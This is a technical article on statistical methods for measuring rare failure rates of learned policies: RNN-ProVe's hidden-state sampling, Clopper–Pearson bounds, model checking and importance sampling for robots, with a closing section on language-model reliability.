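RNN-ProVe, the method of Marzari and Marchesini, needs a simulator but no equations for the environment. It learns from examples which hidden states are feasible, in four steps:

1. While the policy trains, RNN-ProVe records pairs (s, h), where s is the true state of the environment and h is the policy's hidden state at that moment. Training includes a good deal of exploration, so the pairs also come from clumsy routes that a finished policy would rarely take.
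2. It trains a classifier, a small neural network that takes a pair (s, h) and predicts whether the policy can have the hidden state h in the state s.
3. The developer chooses a state to check, such as the robot standing next to an obstacle. RNN-ProVe draws random vectors from H and keeps those that the classifier accepts for this state.
4. It feeds each accepted vector into the policy together with the observation for that state. The estimate is the number of violations divided by the number of accepted vectors.

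The classifier needs the true state because two places on the grid can look the same to the robot but be reached through different histories. The policy never receives the true state, so a developer can use RNN-ProVe on a policy that will later run on observations alone.

The recorded pairs represent H* imperfectly. If training never takes the robot along some route, the classifier has no examples of the memories that route produces. The network's weights also change during training, so the final network may never produce a hidden state recorded in an early run. The developer can avoid this second problem by replaying the old histories through the final network.

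A subtler problem is that the feasible hidden states have zero total volume. In the toy network of the earlier sections, they were 0, 1 and 2 after one step, and three points on a line have a total length of zero. On a grid with finitely many observations and actions, the feasible hidden states are also separate points, so a random vector will practically never hit one exactly. Yet the classifier accepted about 13% of the random vectors on the smallest grid, so nearly all the accepted vectors must be close to feasible hidden states but not feasible themselves. The estimate is still useful if the policy acts the same way on a feasible hidden state as on its neighbours, which is plausible except near the border between two actions.

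### The error budget

Two things can make the estimate wrong: the classifier can misjudge which vectors are feasible, and the sample can be unrepresentative by chance. Marzari and Marchesini divide the total error η into three parts,

η = ê + η₁ + η₂.

Here ê is the classifier's error rate on M held-out pairs, η₁ allows for the uncertainty in measuring ê, and η₂ allows for chance in the N accepted vectors. The probability δ that the guarantee fails has two parts, δ₁ for the classifier and δ₂ for the sample.

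The sample sizes follow from Hoeffding's inequality. If N independent trials each either produce a violation or do not, the observed share differs from the true one by η₂ or more with probability at most

2 exp(−2Nη₂²).

Setting this equal to δ₂ and solving for N gives the required number of accepted vectors, and the same calculation gives M:

N ≥ ln(2/δ₂) / (2η₂²)

M ≥ ln(2/δ₁) / (2η₁²)

Marzari and Marchesini state in Theorem 2 that with samples of these sizes, the estimated volume of the violating set, as a share of the volume of H, is within η of its true value with probability at least 1 − δ. They prove this by adding the two errors and the two probabilities of failure.

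Their example asks for an error of at most 5% with 99.9% confidence. The classifier is wrong on 1% of the held-out pairs, which leaves 2% each for η₁ and η₂. Half of δ = 0.001 is 0.0005, so each sample needs

ln(2/0.0005) / (2 × 0.02²) = ln(4000) / 0.0008 ≈ 10,368.

The paper prints ln(2000), which would give about 9,501, but its final figure of 10,362 is nearly right. Only accepted vectors count towards N, so if the classifier accepts 13% of the candidates, RNN-ProVe has to draw about 80,000.

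More samples reduce η₁ and η₂ but not ê, so the total cannot fall below the classifier's error rate. That rate is estimated on held-out pairs, but RNN-ProVe applies the classifier to random vectors. Hoeffding's inequality does not guarantee that the classifier is equally accurate on both.

The theorem is about a share of the whole domain H, but RNN-ProVe reports a share of the accepted vectors. In the example where h₁ − h₂ lay between 0.4 and 0.6, the violating memories made up 4.5% of the square but 45% of the feasible band. An error of two percentage points in the first figure corresponds to an error of about 20 percentage points in the second.

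### What the experiments found

Marzari and Marchesini tested RNN-ProVe on the grid task, where the policy must not drive into an obstacle, and on a task in which two robots must push a box that neither can move alone. Each robot sees only the cell in front of it, and a violation occurs when a robot in position at the box does not push. For each version of the tasks, they trained ten policies and averaged the results. The table gives their figures for a million random vectors and 99% confidence. The "unfiltered" column gives the results of uniform sampling without the classifier.

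| Task | Size of hidden state | Violation rate | Stated error η | Unfiltered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 grid | 4 | 1.42% | 1.00% | 23.87% |
| 8 × 8 grid | 8 | 13.37% | 1.05% | 21.24% |
| 16 × 16 grid | 12 | 0.79% | 2.61% | 4.94% |
| Box pushing, 10 × 10 | 16 | 1.18% | 1.76% | – |
| Box pushing, 20 × 20 | 32 | 1.73% | 2.12% | – |

Without the classifier, the violation rate is about 17 times as high on the smallest grid, 1.6 times on the middle one and six times on the largest. Because the ratio varies so much, a developer could not sample without a classifier and then correct the result by a fixed factor.

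The best evidence that the classifier works comes from the 4 × 4 grid, which is small enough to determine the feasible memories exactly. Marzari and Marchesini adapted an existing verifier for recurrent networks to compute the violation rate without sampling. The adapted verifier gave 1.44% with the exact feasible memories and 1.43% with the classifier, and RNN-ProVe's estimate was 1.42%. On the 8 × 8 grid, the adapted verifier gave 13.01% and RNN-ProVe 13.37%, but both used the classifier, so their agreement doesn't test the classifier's accuracy. The larger tasks, where a classifier is most needed, have no such exact check.

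RNN-ProVe was also much faster than the adapted verifier. With a million random vectors, it took between 0.02 and 0.05 seconds on every task, which can hardly include training the classifier. The verifier took almost four minutes on the 4 × 4 grid and more than 17 on the 8 × 8 grid, and it did not finish within 45 minutes on the 16 × 16 grid.

On the 8 × 8 grid, the violations clustered in particular cells near obstacles, even though the policies had scored well in training. A developer could use these locations to decide where the policy needs more training. The 13.37% figure includes memories that may hardly ever arise, so it does not mean that the robot crashes in 13% of its runs.

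The results for the 16 × 16 grid and for box pushing are less informative because the stated error is larger than the estimate. A violation rate of 0.79% with an error of 2.61% is compatible with no violations. An observed violation doesn't rule out a rate of zero here, as it normally would, because the vector that caused it may not be feasible.

The true rate on the 16 × 16 grid could also be much higher than 3.4%, the sum of the estimate and the error, because of the mismatch in the theorem. The classifier was wrong on 1.64% of the held-out pairs. If it was wrong equally often on the million random vectors, it made about 16,400 mistakes. It accepted only 127,015 of those vectors, and about 1,000 of the accepted ones led to violations. In the worst case, if every mistake was the rejection of a feasible memory that leads to a violation, the true share of feasible memories that fail would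 be about 12%. Nothing suggests that the mistakes were this one-sided, but the theorem does not rule it out.

Marzari and Marchesini note that their method works only with discrete states, observations and actions, so it could not handle the Turtlebot's continuous distance readings. They suggest dividing continuous values into finitely many steps, but leave this to future work. They also consider the method a poor fit for very small problems, where listing all the histories is simpler, and for very rare violations. Measuring a violation rate of around 1 in 10,000 would require a total error below 0.01%. Sampling alone would then require more than 400 million accepted vectors at 99.9% confidence, and even the most accurate classifier in the experiments has an error rate of 0.01%, which already reaches the limit on total error.

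## Is the share of failing histories the same as the frequency of failure?

The two usually differ because the share counts each feasible history once, while the frequency counts each history as often as it occurs. Suppose a policy has four feasible histories, A to D, when it reaches a certain decision, and exactly one leads to a violation. The table gives the share and the frequency for each history that could be the failing one.

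| Failing history | Its probability | Share of histories that fail | Failure frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 25% | 90% |
| B | 0.09 | 25% | 9% |
| C | 0.009 | 25% | 0.9% |
| D | 0.001 | 25% | 0.1% |

Both quantities are averages of the same indicator. Let F(h) be 1 if the history h leads to a violation and 0 otherwise, let P(h) be the probability that the policy and its environment produce h, and let n be the number of feasible histories. Then

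share = Σ (1/n) × F(h)

frequency = Σ P(h) × F(h).

It follows that

frequency = share × (average probability of the failing histories) / (average probability of all histories).

The share and the frequency are equal when the failing histories are, on average, as likely as the rest, which is always true if all histories are equally likely. They are also equal if every history fails or none does, but otherwise their agreement is a coincidence. The formula also limits how far the frequency can exceed the share. If no history is more than three times as likely as the average history, a share of 1% implies a frequency of at most 3%.

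Software engineers make the same distinction between the number of faults in a program and how often it fails. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) cites a study of nine large IBM products in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of use. Removing 100 of these faults would prevent one failure every 50 years, a tenth as many as removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years.

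The share of inputs that a classifier gets wrong can be higher or lower than how often it fails in use. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, divided the possible inputs into small cells and estimated the error rate in each. They averaged these rates first with equal weights, then with weights estimated from the data for how often inputs fall into each cell. For handwritten digits, the average was 10.7% with equal weights and 3.7% with the estimated weights. For an artificial set of points in a square, it was 0.30% with equal weights and 0.49% with the estimated weights, because the errors lay where the points were densest. For another artificial set, with points spread almost evenly, the two averages were 0.80% and 0.83%.

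A violation rate can therefore be lower than the failure frequency. Marchesini, Corsi and Farinelli (2021), in *Benchmarking Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning in Aquatic Navigation*, describe it as an upper bound on the real probability of undesired behaviour, but history A in the table is a counterexample. Corsi, Marchesini and Farinelli (2020) had been more careful in *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Reinforcement Learning Models using Semi-Formal Verification*, where they wrote that such rates "do not measure the true probability" of a violation, since some situations arise more often than others.

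Their experiments support the earlier statement. In the 2021 work, they trained policies to steer a small boat around obstacles and kept those with the highest success rates. One rule was not to turn left with an obstacle close on the left. The average violation rate for this rule was 9.3% for policies from one random seed and 0% for policies from another. In the 2020 work, a Turtlebot policy violated its collision rules on a growing share of inputs late in training, even though it was already completing its task reliably. It had begun to take shorter paths that passed closer to the obstacles.

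A policy helps determine how often each of its histories occurs, whereas a classifier's users determine which inputs are common. Suppose only history D fails, and retraining changes only which corridor the robot prefers at the start, raising D's probability from 0.1% to 90%. The policy still makes the same choice after each of the four histories, so the share of failing histories is still 25%, but the failure frequency is 900 times as high.

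### From decisions to episodes

A failure frequency also depends on the unit. If a policy fails in 0.1% of its decisions and an episode consists of 50 independent decisions, the probability of at least one failure in an episode is

1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 4.9%.

Decisions in a closed loop are rarely independent, since the robot stays in the same building and its hidden state carries over from one step to the next. Suppose that one building in a thousand has a kind of door that makes the policy fail at all 50 decisions, and that it never fails anywhere else. It still fails in 0.1% of its decisions, but now only 0.1% of episodes contain a failure. At the other extreme, no episode contains more than one failure, and 5% of episodes are affected. In general,

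episode frequency = decision frequency × decisions per episode / failures per failing episode,

where the last two quantities are averages. A frequency of 0.1% per decision is thus compatible with anything from 0.1% to 5% per episode. If the first collision ends the run, failures cannot pile up in one episode, and the true figure is close to the upper end.

Zhao warns that 2,000 dependent test observations can contain far less information than 2,000 independent trials, so confidence intervals that assume independence can be too narrow.

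Some failure rates cover only one kind of decision. RNN-ProVe, for instance, checks the policy in a state that the developer chooses. If a robot drives into an obstacle on 2% of its visits to a certain cell, and visits that cell once in every 50 episodes, it crashes there in 0.04% of episodes.

### What RNN-ProVe's percentage measures

The share of failing histories can differ from the frequency of failure, because RNN-ProVe does not use the probabilities of the histories. Its classifier only labels hidden states as feasible or infeasible, so the final percentage gives equal weight to a feasible state that arises in nearly every run and one that arises once in a million runs. Marzari and Marchesini are therefore not correct in general when they write that the volume of the violating set, relative to the volume of H, "corresponds to the probability that the current policy exhibits an undesired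 behavior", or when they describe their certificates as estimates of how frequently undesired behaviours occur.

Theorem 2 concerns a share of H, but RNN-ProVe reports a share of the accepted vectors. This mismatch is large on the 16 × 16 grid, where violations make up 0.79% of the accepted vectors but only 0.10% of all one million candidates.

The gap between these two shares would remain even with a perfect classifier and unlimited samples, but the proof of Theorem 2 treats it as part of the classifier's error. The percentages that Marzari and Marchesini report need a different bound, because the theorem's bound would make sense only for an estimate that divides by all the candidates.

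Taken literally, the definition would make the violating share of H zero for every policy, including one that fails every time, because the feasible hidden states have zero volume. In practice, RNN-ProVe measures a region around the feasible hidden states, and the classifier determines its size.

The classifier's mistakes can make the percentage too high as well as too low. If its error rate of 1.64% on the 16 × 16 grid held for all the candidates, and every mistake were to accept an infeasible vector, about 13% of the accepted set would be infeasible. There would be 16 times as many infeasible vectors as violations found, so all the violations could be spurious.

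Whether the error rate holds for the candidates depends on how Marzari and Marchesini made the infeasible examples, which they do not explain. They could have drawn random vectors from H or paired real hidden states with the wrong grid cells. The candidates are random vectors, so only the first kind of example would directly test the classifier on its actual task.

The results for the 4 × 4 grid suggest that the test contained few such vectors. The classifier was right on 99.97% of the held-out pairs, yet it accepted 12.7% of the random candidates, hardly any of which can be exactly feasible. If even a tenth of the held-out pairs had been similar random vectors labelled as infeasible, its error rate should have been above 1%, not 0.03%. Alternatively, Marzari and Marchesini may have labelled vectors close to a feasible hidden state as feasible too, in which case the result depends on what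 they counted as close.

### Histories from training

Marzari and Marchesini do not say whether they used the network's final weights to recompute the hidden states recorded during training. The toy network from the earlier sections shows why this matters. With its original weights, the observations 1 and 2 produce a hidden state of 3, and the margin, the hidden state minus 2.5, is 0.5. If further training halves the weight on the old hidden state, the same observations produce 0.5 × 1 + 2 = 2.5, the margin is 0, and the policy fails. A check that used the stored value of 3 would miss this failure.

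Outdated hidden states are a familiar problem in training recurrent policies. Kapturowski, Ostrovski and colleagues, in *Recurrent Experience Replay in Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, studied their effects and changed the training procedure to reduce them. *Generalization, Mayhems and Limits in Recurrent Proximal Policy Optimization* (2022) describes an algorithm that can recompute hidden states before each pass over the data. *Recurrent Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Have to be Slow* (2025) discusses another remedy, which is to run the network on some earlier observations so that its hidden state becomes more accurate before learning begins.

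Recomputing the hidden states would not remove the effect of exploration. The navigation policies were trained with the DRQN algorithm, which generates its training episodes by taking the highest-scoring action most of the time and an exploratory action the rest of the time (*Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, 2022). On a 10 × 10 box-pushing grid, *Asynchronous Actor-Critic for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) starts some of its methods with entirely random actions and lowers the share of random actions to 5% over the first 6,000 of 40,000 episodes.

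With such a schedule on the navigation grid, a detour that requires three particular wrong moves in a row would have a probability of 1 in 64 at the start of training, when the robot picks each of the four directions equally often, and about 2 in a million at the end. If the finished policy takes no random actions, it may never make the detour. Such detours broaden the classifier's coverage, but "policy-induced" then refers to the histories of many unfinished policies with random actions mixed in, rather than those of the policy the developer will deploy.

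The difference could be extreme on the navigation grid. The robot always starts in the same corner, and the obstacles do not move. Every episode is identical if the layout is also the same each time, moves always succeed, and the finished policy always takes the highest-scoring action. The policy then crashes in all of its episodes or in none, whatever its violation rate.

### When equal weights are useful

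RNN-ProVe's close agreement with the exact calculation on the 4 × 4 grid suggests that the method can estimate the share of failing histories well on a small problem, despite the gap in the proof. The agreement is not evidence about the frequency of failure. Both calculations give the feasible hidden states equal weight, so their results would agree just as closely even if the finished policy never crashed.

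Marzari and Marchesini also interpret their percentages more carefully, as the likelihood of undesired behaviour when the policy reaches a state "from arbitrary feasible histories". They suggest that this indicates how well the policy copes with noisy or unpredictable interactions. This use is sensible because, if a wheel slips or someone moves the robot, it may reach an obstacle by a route it would never have chosen. A policy that fails after many such routes is fragile even if it does well in ordinary runs.

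Another defence of equal weights is that developers often don't know which histories will be common after deployment. Marzari and colleagues explicitly assume equal weights for networks without memory, interpreting the violation rate as the probability of a violation on a uniformly drawn input. Developers can use this rate to compare policies under the same conditions.

Equal weights are not fully neutral, because the share depends on what counts as one history. Suppose that the robot can also sense whether a lamp is on, and that the lamp's state varies between runs only for A, the failing history in the table. A then becomes two histories, both of which fail. The share rises from one in four to two in five, although the robot behaves as before and the failure frequency is still 90%. With hidden states, the network's encoding has a similar effect, since histories that it spreads over a larger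 region of H receive more weight.

When the probabilities are uncertain, Zhao suggests working with a set of plausible values instead of a single guess. If D is the failing history and the developer knows only that it occurs in 0.1% to 2% of cases, the failure frequency is in the same range. If the developer knows nothing about the probabilities, the failure frequency could be anything from 0% to 100%, and 25% is only one possibility.

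If the developer knows the probabilities, they can still test all four histories equally often and correct the results by multiplying each one by P(h)/(1/n). For history C, this factor is 0.009/0.25 = 0.036. If only C fails, the share of 25% becomes 0.25 × 0.036 = 0.9%, which is the failure frequency in the table.

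## How is failure frequency measured by running the policy?

The correction for history C needed the probability of every history. A developer who runs the policy does not need these probabilities, because running it produces histories at their natural rates. A policy with memory needs no special treatment, provided its hidden state starts each test episode as it would in use.

In the simplest test, a developer runs N independent episodes, with starting conditions drawn at random in the proportions expected in use, and labels each episode a success or a failure using a precise rule. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (He, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tests policies for a four-legged robot, the Go2, in a simulator. An episode counts as a failure if the robot's body drops below 15 centimetres or tilts by more than about 75 degrees, if its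 body or thighs hit something with a force above 80 newtons, if it gets stuck, or if it does not reach the end of the terrain in time. Without the time limit, the same policy could have a lower failure frequency.

### What a count of failures proves

If k of N episodes fail, the natural estimate of the failure frequency p is k/N. An estimate of zero does not mean that the policy never fails, so the developer also needs an upper bound. For a given p, the probability of seeing k or fewer failures is

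Σ (N choose j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(N − j), summed over j from 0 to k.

This probability falls as p rises, and the Clopper–Pearson upper bound is the value of p at which it equals δ. If the true frequency were above the bound, a result at least this good would have probability less than δ, so the bound holds with confidence 1 − δ. It uses the exact binomial distribution, so it is valid for any N.

With no failures, only the term (1 − p)^N remains. Setting it equal to δ gives the bound

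p ≤ 1 − δ^(1/N).

A developer can show with 95% confidence that p is below 0.001 by running 2,995 episodes without a failure, since ln(0.05)/ln(0.999) ≈ 2,994.2. After N episodes without a failure, the 95% upper bound on p is approximately 3/N.

Hoeffding's inequality, which gave RNN-ProVe's sample sizes, needs far more episodes here. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) uses its one-sided form, which takes about 1.5 million episodes, 500 times as many, to show with 95% confidence that the true frequency is at most 0.001 above the observed one. The inequality's margin is the same however many failures are observed, so it must be wide enough for a policy that fails half the time, when results vary most from one test to the next. The Clopper–Pearson bound is tighter when failures are rare because results then vary much less.

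A test that allows no failures in 2,995 episodes is hard to pass. A policy with a failure frequency of 0.0005, half the limit, passes only 22% of the time. To pass 95% of the time, a policy must fail no more than about once in 58,000 episodes. If one episode fails, the upper bound on the failure frequency rises to 0.0016. A developer who wants to allow one failure needs about 4,740 episodes and should decide this in advance, because the stated confidence assumes a fixed plan. Repeated attempts also reduce that confidence. If a developer tests 20 policies that each have a failure frequency of exactly 0.001, the chance that at least one passes is 64%.

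Even the efficient bound requires a lot of testing when the limit is very low. Uesato and colleagues imagine a car maker for whom one crash outweighs 100 million miles of faultless driving. The car is worth deploying only if it crashes less than once in 100 million miles, and showing this with 95% confidence takes about 300 million miles without a crash.

### When episodes are not independent

The formulas apply to N independent episodes, but if the policy and the simulator are both deterministic, repeating a start only repeats the episode. Suppose a developer runs 3,000 episodes without a failure, 30 from each of 100 different starts. The test contains only 100 independent results, so the upper bound on the failure rate is 3% rather than 0.1%.

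Repeated runs from the same start are more informative if chance affects each run, but they still share that start. On LIBERO, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, He and colleagues ran each policy three times from each of 2,000 starts. They averaged the three results for each start before calculating the uncertainty, so the 6,000 runs did not count as 6,000 separate starts. They also repeated the calculation treating each task as one unit, since starts within a task may fail for the same reason.

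Episodes can also influence each other, for instance if a battery runs down from one to the next or if nobody resets the hidden state. Choosing a policy by its test results can make its failure rate look too low. He et al. caution that the lowest failure rates in their training curves may be too optimistic for this reason, because they used the same test to pick those rounds. Testing the chosen policy again on fresh episodes avoids this problem. More episodes do not help if the starting conditions or the simulator are unrealistic, because the bound then applies to the wrong environment.

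### Calculating the probability from a model

Carr and colleagues used probabilistic model checking to calculate their controllers' chances of success from a model of the environment. The technique also works directly on some networks. In *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Gross and Spieker (2024) start at the initial state, query the policy for the probability of each action, and add every state these actions can lead to. They repeat this for each new state until no more appear, then combine the policy's probabilities with the environment's to get a Markov chain.

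In their small example, the policy chooses "up" with probability 0.3 and "down" with probability 0.7 in state A. "Up" leads to B with probability 0.2 and to C with probability 0.8, while "down" leads to C with probability 0.4 and to D with probability 0.6. The probability of moving from A to C is therefore

0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.52,

and the probability of moving from A to D is 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. Once the chain is complete, the probability r(s) of ever failing from state s follows from the equations

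r(s) = Σ T(s, s′) × r(s′),

where T(s, s′) is the probability of moving from s to s′. The value of r is 1 in states that count as failures and 0 in states from which no failure is possible.

In a benchmark called Avoidance, the probability of a collision within 100 steps came to 0.84. The chain had 15,625 states, and the calculation took 22 minutes. Sampling could have estimated such a high probability faster, but the calculation takes no longer when failures are rare, because its running time depends on the number of states and transitions. The size of the network matters little, since the method only queries the policy. But the method requires finitely many states and actions, and a policy without memory. If the policy had memory, its hidden state would have to become part of the chain's state, which is why Carr and colleagues first reduced the hidden state to a few values.

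When there are too many states to list, a program can put them into groups. *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann, 2026) defines the groups by conditions such as x + y ≤ 1. A solver checks which actions the policy can take in at least one state of each group. The grouped model allows everything that any state in a group allows, so its highest failure probability is an upper bound on the true one. For a lower bound, the program collects paths to failure and checks whether the policy can follow them from a common starting state. If the policy can't, the program splits the groups further and tries again.

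Vinzent and colleagues tested this on policies for stacking blocks, solving a sliding-tile puzzle and delivering packages. Within 12 hours and 4 gigabytes of memory, their program narrowed the failure probability to an interval no wider than 0.05 in 16 of 32 cases. For one block-stacking policy, the interval was 0.17 to 0.19 after about two hours. In ten of the 16 cases, the failure probability was at least 0.95, so those policies were poor. Five general-purpose model checkers together solved only one of the 32 cases.

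These probabilities are for the worst case, in which the policy starts from the state where it is most likely to fail and, wherever the model leaves open what happens next, the most harmful possibility occurs. The failure frequency can be much lower over ordinary starting states. An interval of 0.05 is also too wide to be useful for a policy that fails once in thousands of episodes.

### Testing where failures are likely

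Without a suitable model, the developer has to run episodes, and measuring rare failures takes many of them. The typical relative error of the estimate k/N is about 1/√(Np), so reducing it to 10% takes about 100 failures. The Go2 policy fails in 0.0358% of episodes, or once in about 2,800, so observing 100 failures takes about 280,000 episodes.

Importance sampling produces more failures from the same number of episodes. The developer tests risky starting conditions more often than they naturally occur, then gives each failure from such a start less weight. Let P(x) be the natural probability of the start x, q(x) its probability in the test, and f(x) the probability that the policy fails from there. Then

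p = Σ P(x) × f(x) = Σ q(x) × [P(x)/q(x)] × f(x).

The last expression is an average over starts drawn from q, with each failure counting as P(x)/q(x) instead of 1. To estimate p, the developer adds these weights for all the failed episodes and divides by N. The estimate is correct on average for any q, as long as every start from which the policy can fail has some chance of being tested. This is the same correction as for history C, except that the developer needs only the probabilities of the starts, not of whole histories.

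Suppose that the floor is wet in 1% of episodes, and that a robot fails in 5% of these and never on a dry floor. Its failure frequency is 0.05%. In 10,000 ordinary episodes, the developer can expect five failures, and the typical error of the estimate is about 45%. If instead half of the 10,000 episodes take place on a wet floor, the developer can expect 250 failures. Each has a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, so the estimate is

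250 × 0.02 / 10,000 = 0.05%.

The answer is the same, but its typical error is now about 6%. Ordinary testing would need about 50 times as many episodes to be as precise.

The variance of the estimate depends on q through the sum Σ P(x)² × f(x)/q(x), which Uesato and colleagues show is smallest when q(x) is proportional to P(x) × √f(x). For example, if two starts are equally common, and the policy fails from one 4% of the time and from the other 1% of the time, the riskier start should get twice as many test episodes.

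### Learning from weaker versions of a policy

In practice, nobody knows f(x), and training a predictor to estimate it requires examples of failures. Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind faced this problem in 2018 with a simulated humanoid trained to stand. After fewer than 300,000 training episodes, it fell only about once in 110,000 episodes. A test as long as the training would have produced about three falls, too few to learn which starting poses are dangerous.

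Their solution was to learn from earlier versions of the policy, which fell more often. They trained a failure predictor on the last 200,000 or so training episodes, so it required no new ones. Its inputs were the starting pose, the stage of training, and the amount of random noise that the training procedure had added to the actions. With f̂(x) for the predicted probability of a fall, the test works as follows:

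1. Draw a starting pose at random from the natural distribution.
2. Keep it with probability √f̂(x). Otherwise discard it and draw another.
3. Run the policy from this pose. If it falls, add 1/√f̂(x) to a running total.
4. After N episodes, divide the total by N and multiply by the average of √f̂(x) over a large number of natural poses.

Only the third step involves running the policy, which is the expensive part.

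Uesato and colleagues checked the accuracy of the estimates by measuring the true failure frequency with 20 million ordinary episodes. They then repeated both kinds of test many times with different numbers of episodes. Ordinary testing needed 510,000 episodes to come within a factor of three of the true frequency 95% of the time, and the new method needed 15,000. For a policy that drives a simulated car around randomly generated tracks, ordinary testing needed 11,000 episodes and the new method needed 750.

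The predictor was even more useful for finding a single failure. Each round of the search drew 10,000 poses and ran only the one with the highest predicted risk. Repeating this until the humanoid fell took 33 episodes for a typical policy, instead of 110,000. Rerunning poses that had caused falls during training was simpler and often worked, but one of five humanoid policies had learned to handle all of those poses and still fell from others.

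Another experiment compared 50 versions of the humanoid policy saved at different points in training. After 500,000 ordinary episodes, 36 of them had not failed once, so ordinary testing could not rank those 36. The method with the predictor picked a version that fell less than a third as often as the average of the 36. The failure frequency did not decrease steadily during training, so taking the latest version would have been a worse choice.

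The method assumes that weaker versions of the policy fail in related ways. The predictor can be wrong about how often the final policy falls, as long as it is right about which poses are riskier than others. If it overestimates every risk by a factor of 100, √f̂(x) is ten times too high for every pose. The test still uses the poses in the same proportions, and the factor of ten cancels in the last step. But if the final policy falls from poses that the weaker versions handled well, the predictor makes the test use those poses less often.

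### When the sampler misses a kind of failure

Suppose the robot that has trouble with wet floors also fails every time it starts in front of a glass door, which happens in 0.1% of episodes. Its true failure frequency is now 0.15%. The predictor assigns a low failure risk to glass doors, so only one test episode in 100,000 starts in front of one. The weight of such an episode is 0.001/0.00001 = 100.

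In a test of 10,000 episodes, there is a 90% chance that no episode starts at a glass door. In that case the estimate is about 0.05%, a third of the true value. If one episode starts there, it adds 100/10,000 = 1%, and the estimate jumps to about 1.05%, seven times the true value. The estimate is correct on average over many tests, even though nearly every individual test is wrong. Tests without a glass-door episode also produce results that look consistent, so a confidence interval calculated from them will be misleadingly narrow.

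Uesato and colleagues suggest running an ordinary test alongside the weighted one and using its result if it finds several failures. At worst, this doubles the number of episodes. A similar safeguard draws a share λ of the starts from the risky region and the rest from the natural distribution. Every natural start then keeps at least 1 − λ of its usual probability, so no weight can exceed 1/(1 − λ). With λ = 0.5, about five of the 10,000 episodes would start at a glass door, each with a weight of at most 2, and the chance of missing the door would be less than 1%. The safeguard does little for failures so rare that an ordinary test half as long would also miss them.

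Limiting the weights also makes it possible to prove an upper bound. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* considers a set of starting states that a simplified model has declared safe, and bounds the probability of failure from this set in a more accurate simulation. If m is the average of the weighted outcomes, V their variance and W the largest possible weight, then with confidence 1 − δ

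p ≤ m + √(2V × ln(2/δ)/N) + 7W × ln(2/δ)/(3(N − 1)).

In one experiment, a simulated quadrotor had to stay within a range of heights for five seconds. A learned model identified a risky region of starting states but missed some of the failures. With 15% of a million episodes drawn from this region, the upper bound on the failure probability was 1.38% at a confidence of 99.9999%. The Clopper–Pearson bound from a million ordinary episodes was 1.43%. The true probability, estimated from 100 million episodes, was about 1.37%. The controller was a conventional one, but the bound depends only on the outcomes, so it would also apply to a learned policy.

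Weighted testing is useful when it finds failures, but when a test produces none, the weighted bound is looser than Clopper–Pearson. Only its last term remains, which is about 8.6 × W/N at 95% confidence, compared with 3/N for ordinary episodes. With λ = 0.5, showing that p is below 0.001 would take more than 17,000 failure-free episodes instead of 2,995.

### Weighting every step of an episode

He et al. apply importance sampling at every step of an episode, rather than only at the start. As the Go2 walks, the simulator places a bump or a hollow in its path, chosen from 10,000 combinations of position, radius and height. All combinations are equally likely in an ordinary test, but in the weighted test a small network trained on earlier failures scores each one for risk, and the simulator chooses riskier ones more often.

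The weight of an episode is the product of the weights of its steps, so it can become extremely small or large. Over thirty steps, a weight of 0.8 per step gives about 0.001, and a weight of 1.25 gives about 800. He and colleagues therefore monitor the product and return to equal probabilities when it passes a limit.

Each policy ran for about 120,000 weighted episodes. The original policy failed in at least 681 of them, whereas an ordinary test of that length would have produced about 43 failures. After weighting, the original policy's failure frequency was 0.0358%. An improved system, which switches between the original policy and one trained on risky terrain, had a failure frequency of 0.0147%.

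He and colleagues also applied the method to a real robot arm that puts a banana on a plate, with far fewer trials. The improved system had an estimated failure frequency of 3.72%, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.31% to 6.63%. The estimate came from 50 trials, but their weights were so uneven that a few trials dominated the result. The effective sample size, (ΣW)²/ΣW², where W is the weight of a trial, was only 12.44. They calculated the interval by repeatedly resampling the 50 trials, so it cannot allow for a kind of failure that none of them contained.

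The same risk model determined the training data, the timing of policy switches, and the test conditions. If it underestimates a danger, the robot gets little practice with it and the test rarely includes it. Choosing a small share of the conditions uniformly keeps the estimate correct on average, but a bump whose risk was underestimated can then have a weight of up to 100 at a single step.

### Rare failures of language models

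A language model that writes text piece by piece is also a policy, since it picks each piece based on the text so far. Developers of these models face the same problem with rare failures. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often models get simple mathematical word problems wrong. "Five nines" means 99.999% reliability, or one failure in 100,000. The researchers created about 100,000 versions of each problem by changing names and numbers, and counted a failure when the most common of several answers was wrong.

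The failures were concentrated on a few inputs. In one problem about juggling balls, 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures involved the fraction 2/7. Because of this concentration, the cross-entropy method can learn a good test distribution. The program samples versions of a problem, notes which ones the model gets wrong, makes the names and numbers in those versions more likely, and repeats this ten times. Importance sampling then corrects for the altered frequencies. Uesato and colleagues had rejected the cross-entropy method for their humanoid because it needs some failures to start from, and the humanoid failed too rarely.

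In the best case, the method matched the precision of ordinary sampling while cutting the number of samples by a factor of 156, but in many others the factor was only one to five, and occasionally it saved nothing. On one problem, gpt-oss-20b failed 0.0254% of the time and Qwen2.5-Math-7B 0.0614%, a difference that a typical benchmark would not reveal. When a model made no mistakes in a million samples, the upper end of the 99% Clopper–Pearson interval for its failure rate was 0.00053%. All three models in the study were small. To save computation, Kim and colleagues drew repeatedly from 16 to 40 stored answers per question, so their figures describe these stored answers.

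Safety training can make failures even harder to measure. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, trained a model to compare secret tokens without revealing information through timing. A failure is when a model uses an ordinary comparison, which can leak information. Typically, neither the original nor the trained model fails in 2,000 attempts. The upper bound on the failure rate is then 0.15% for both, so these results don't show whether the training helped.

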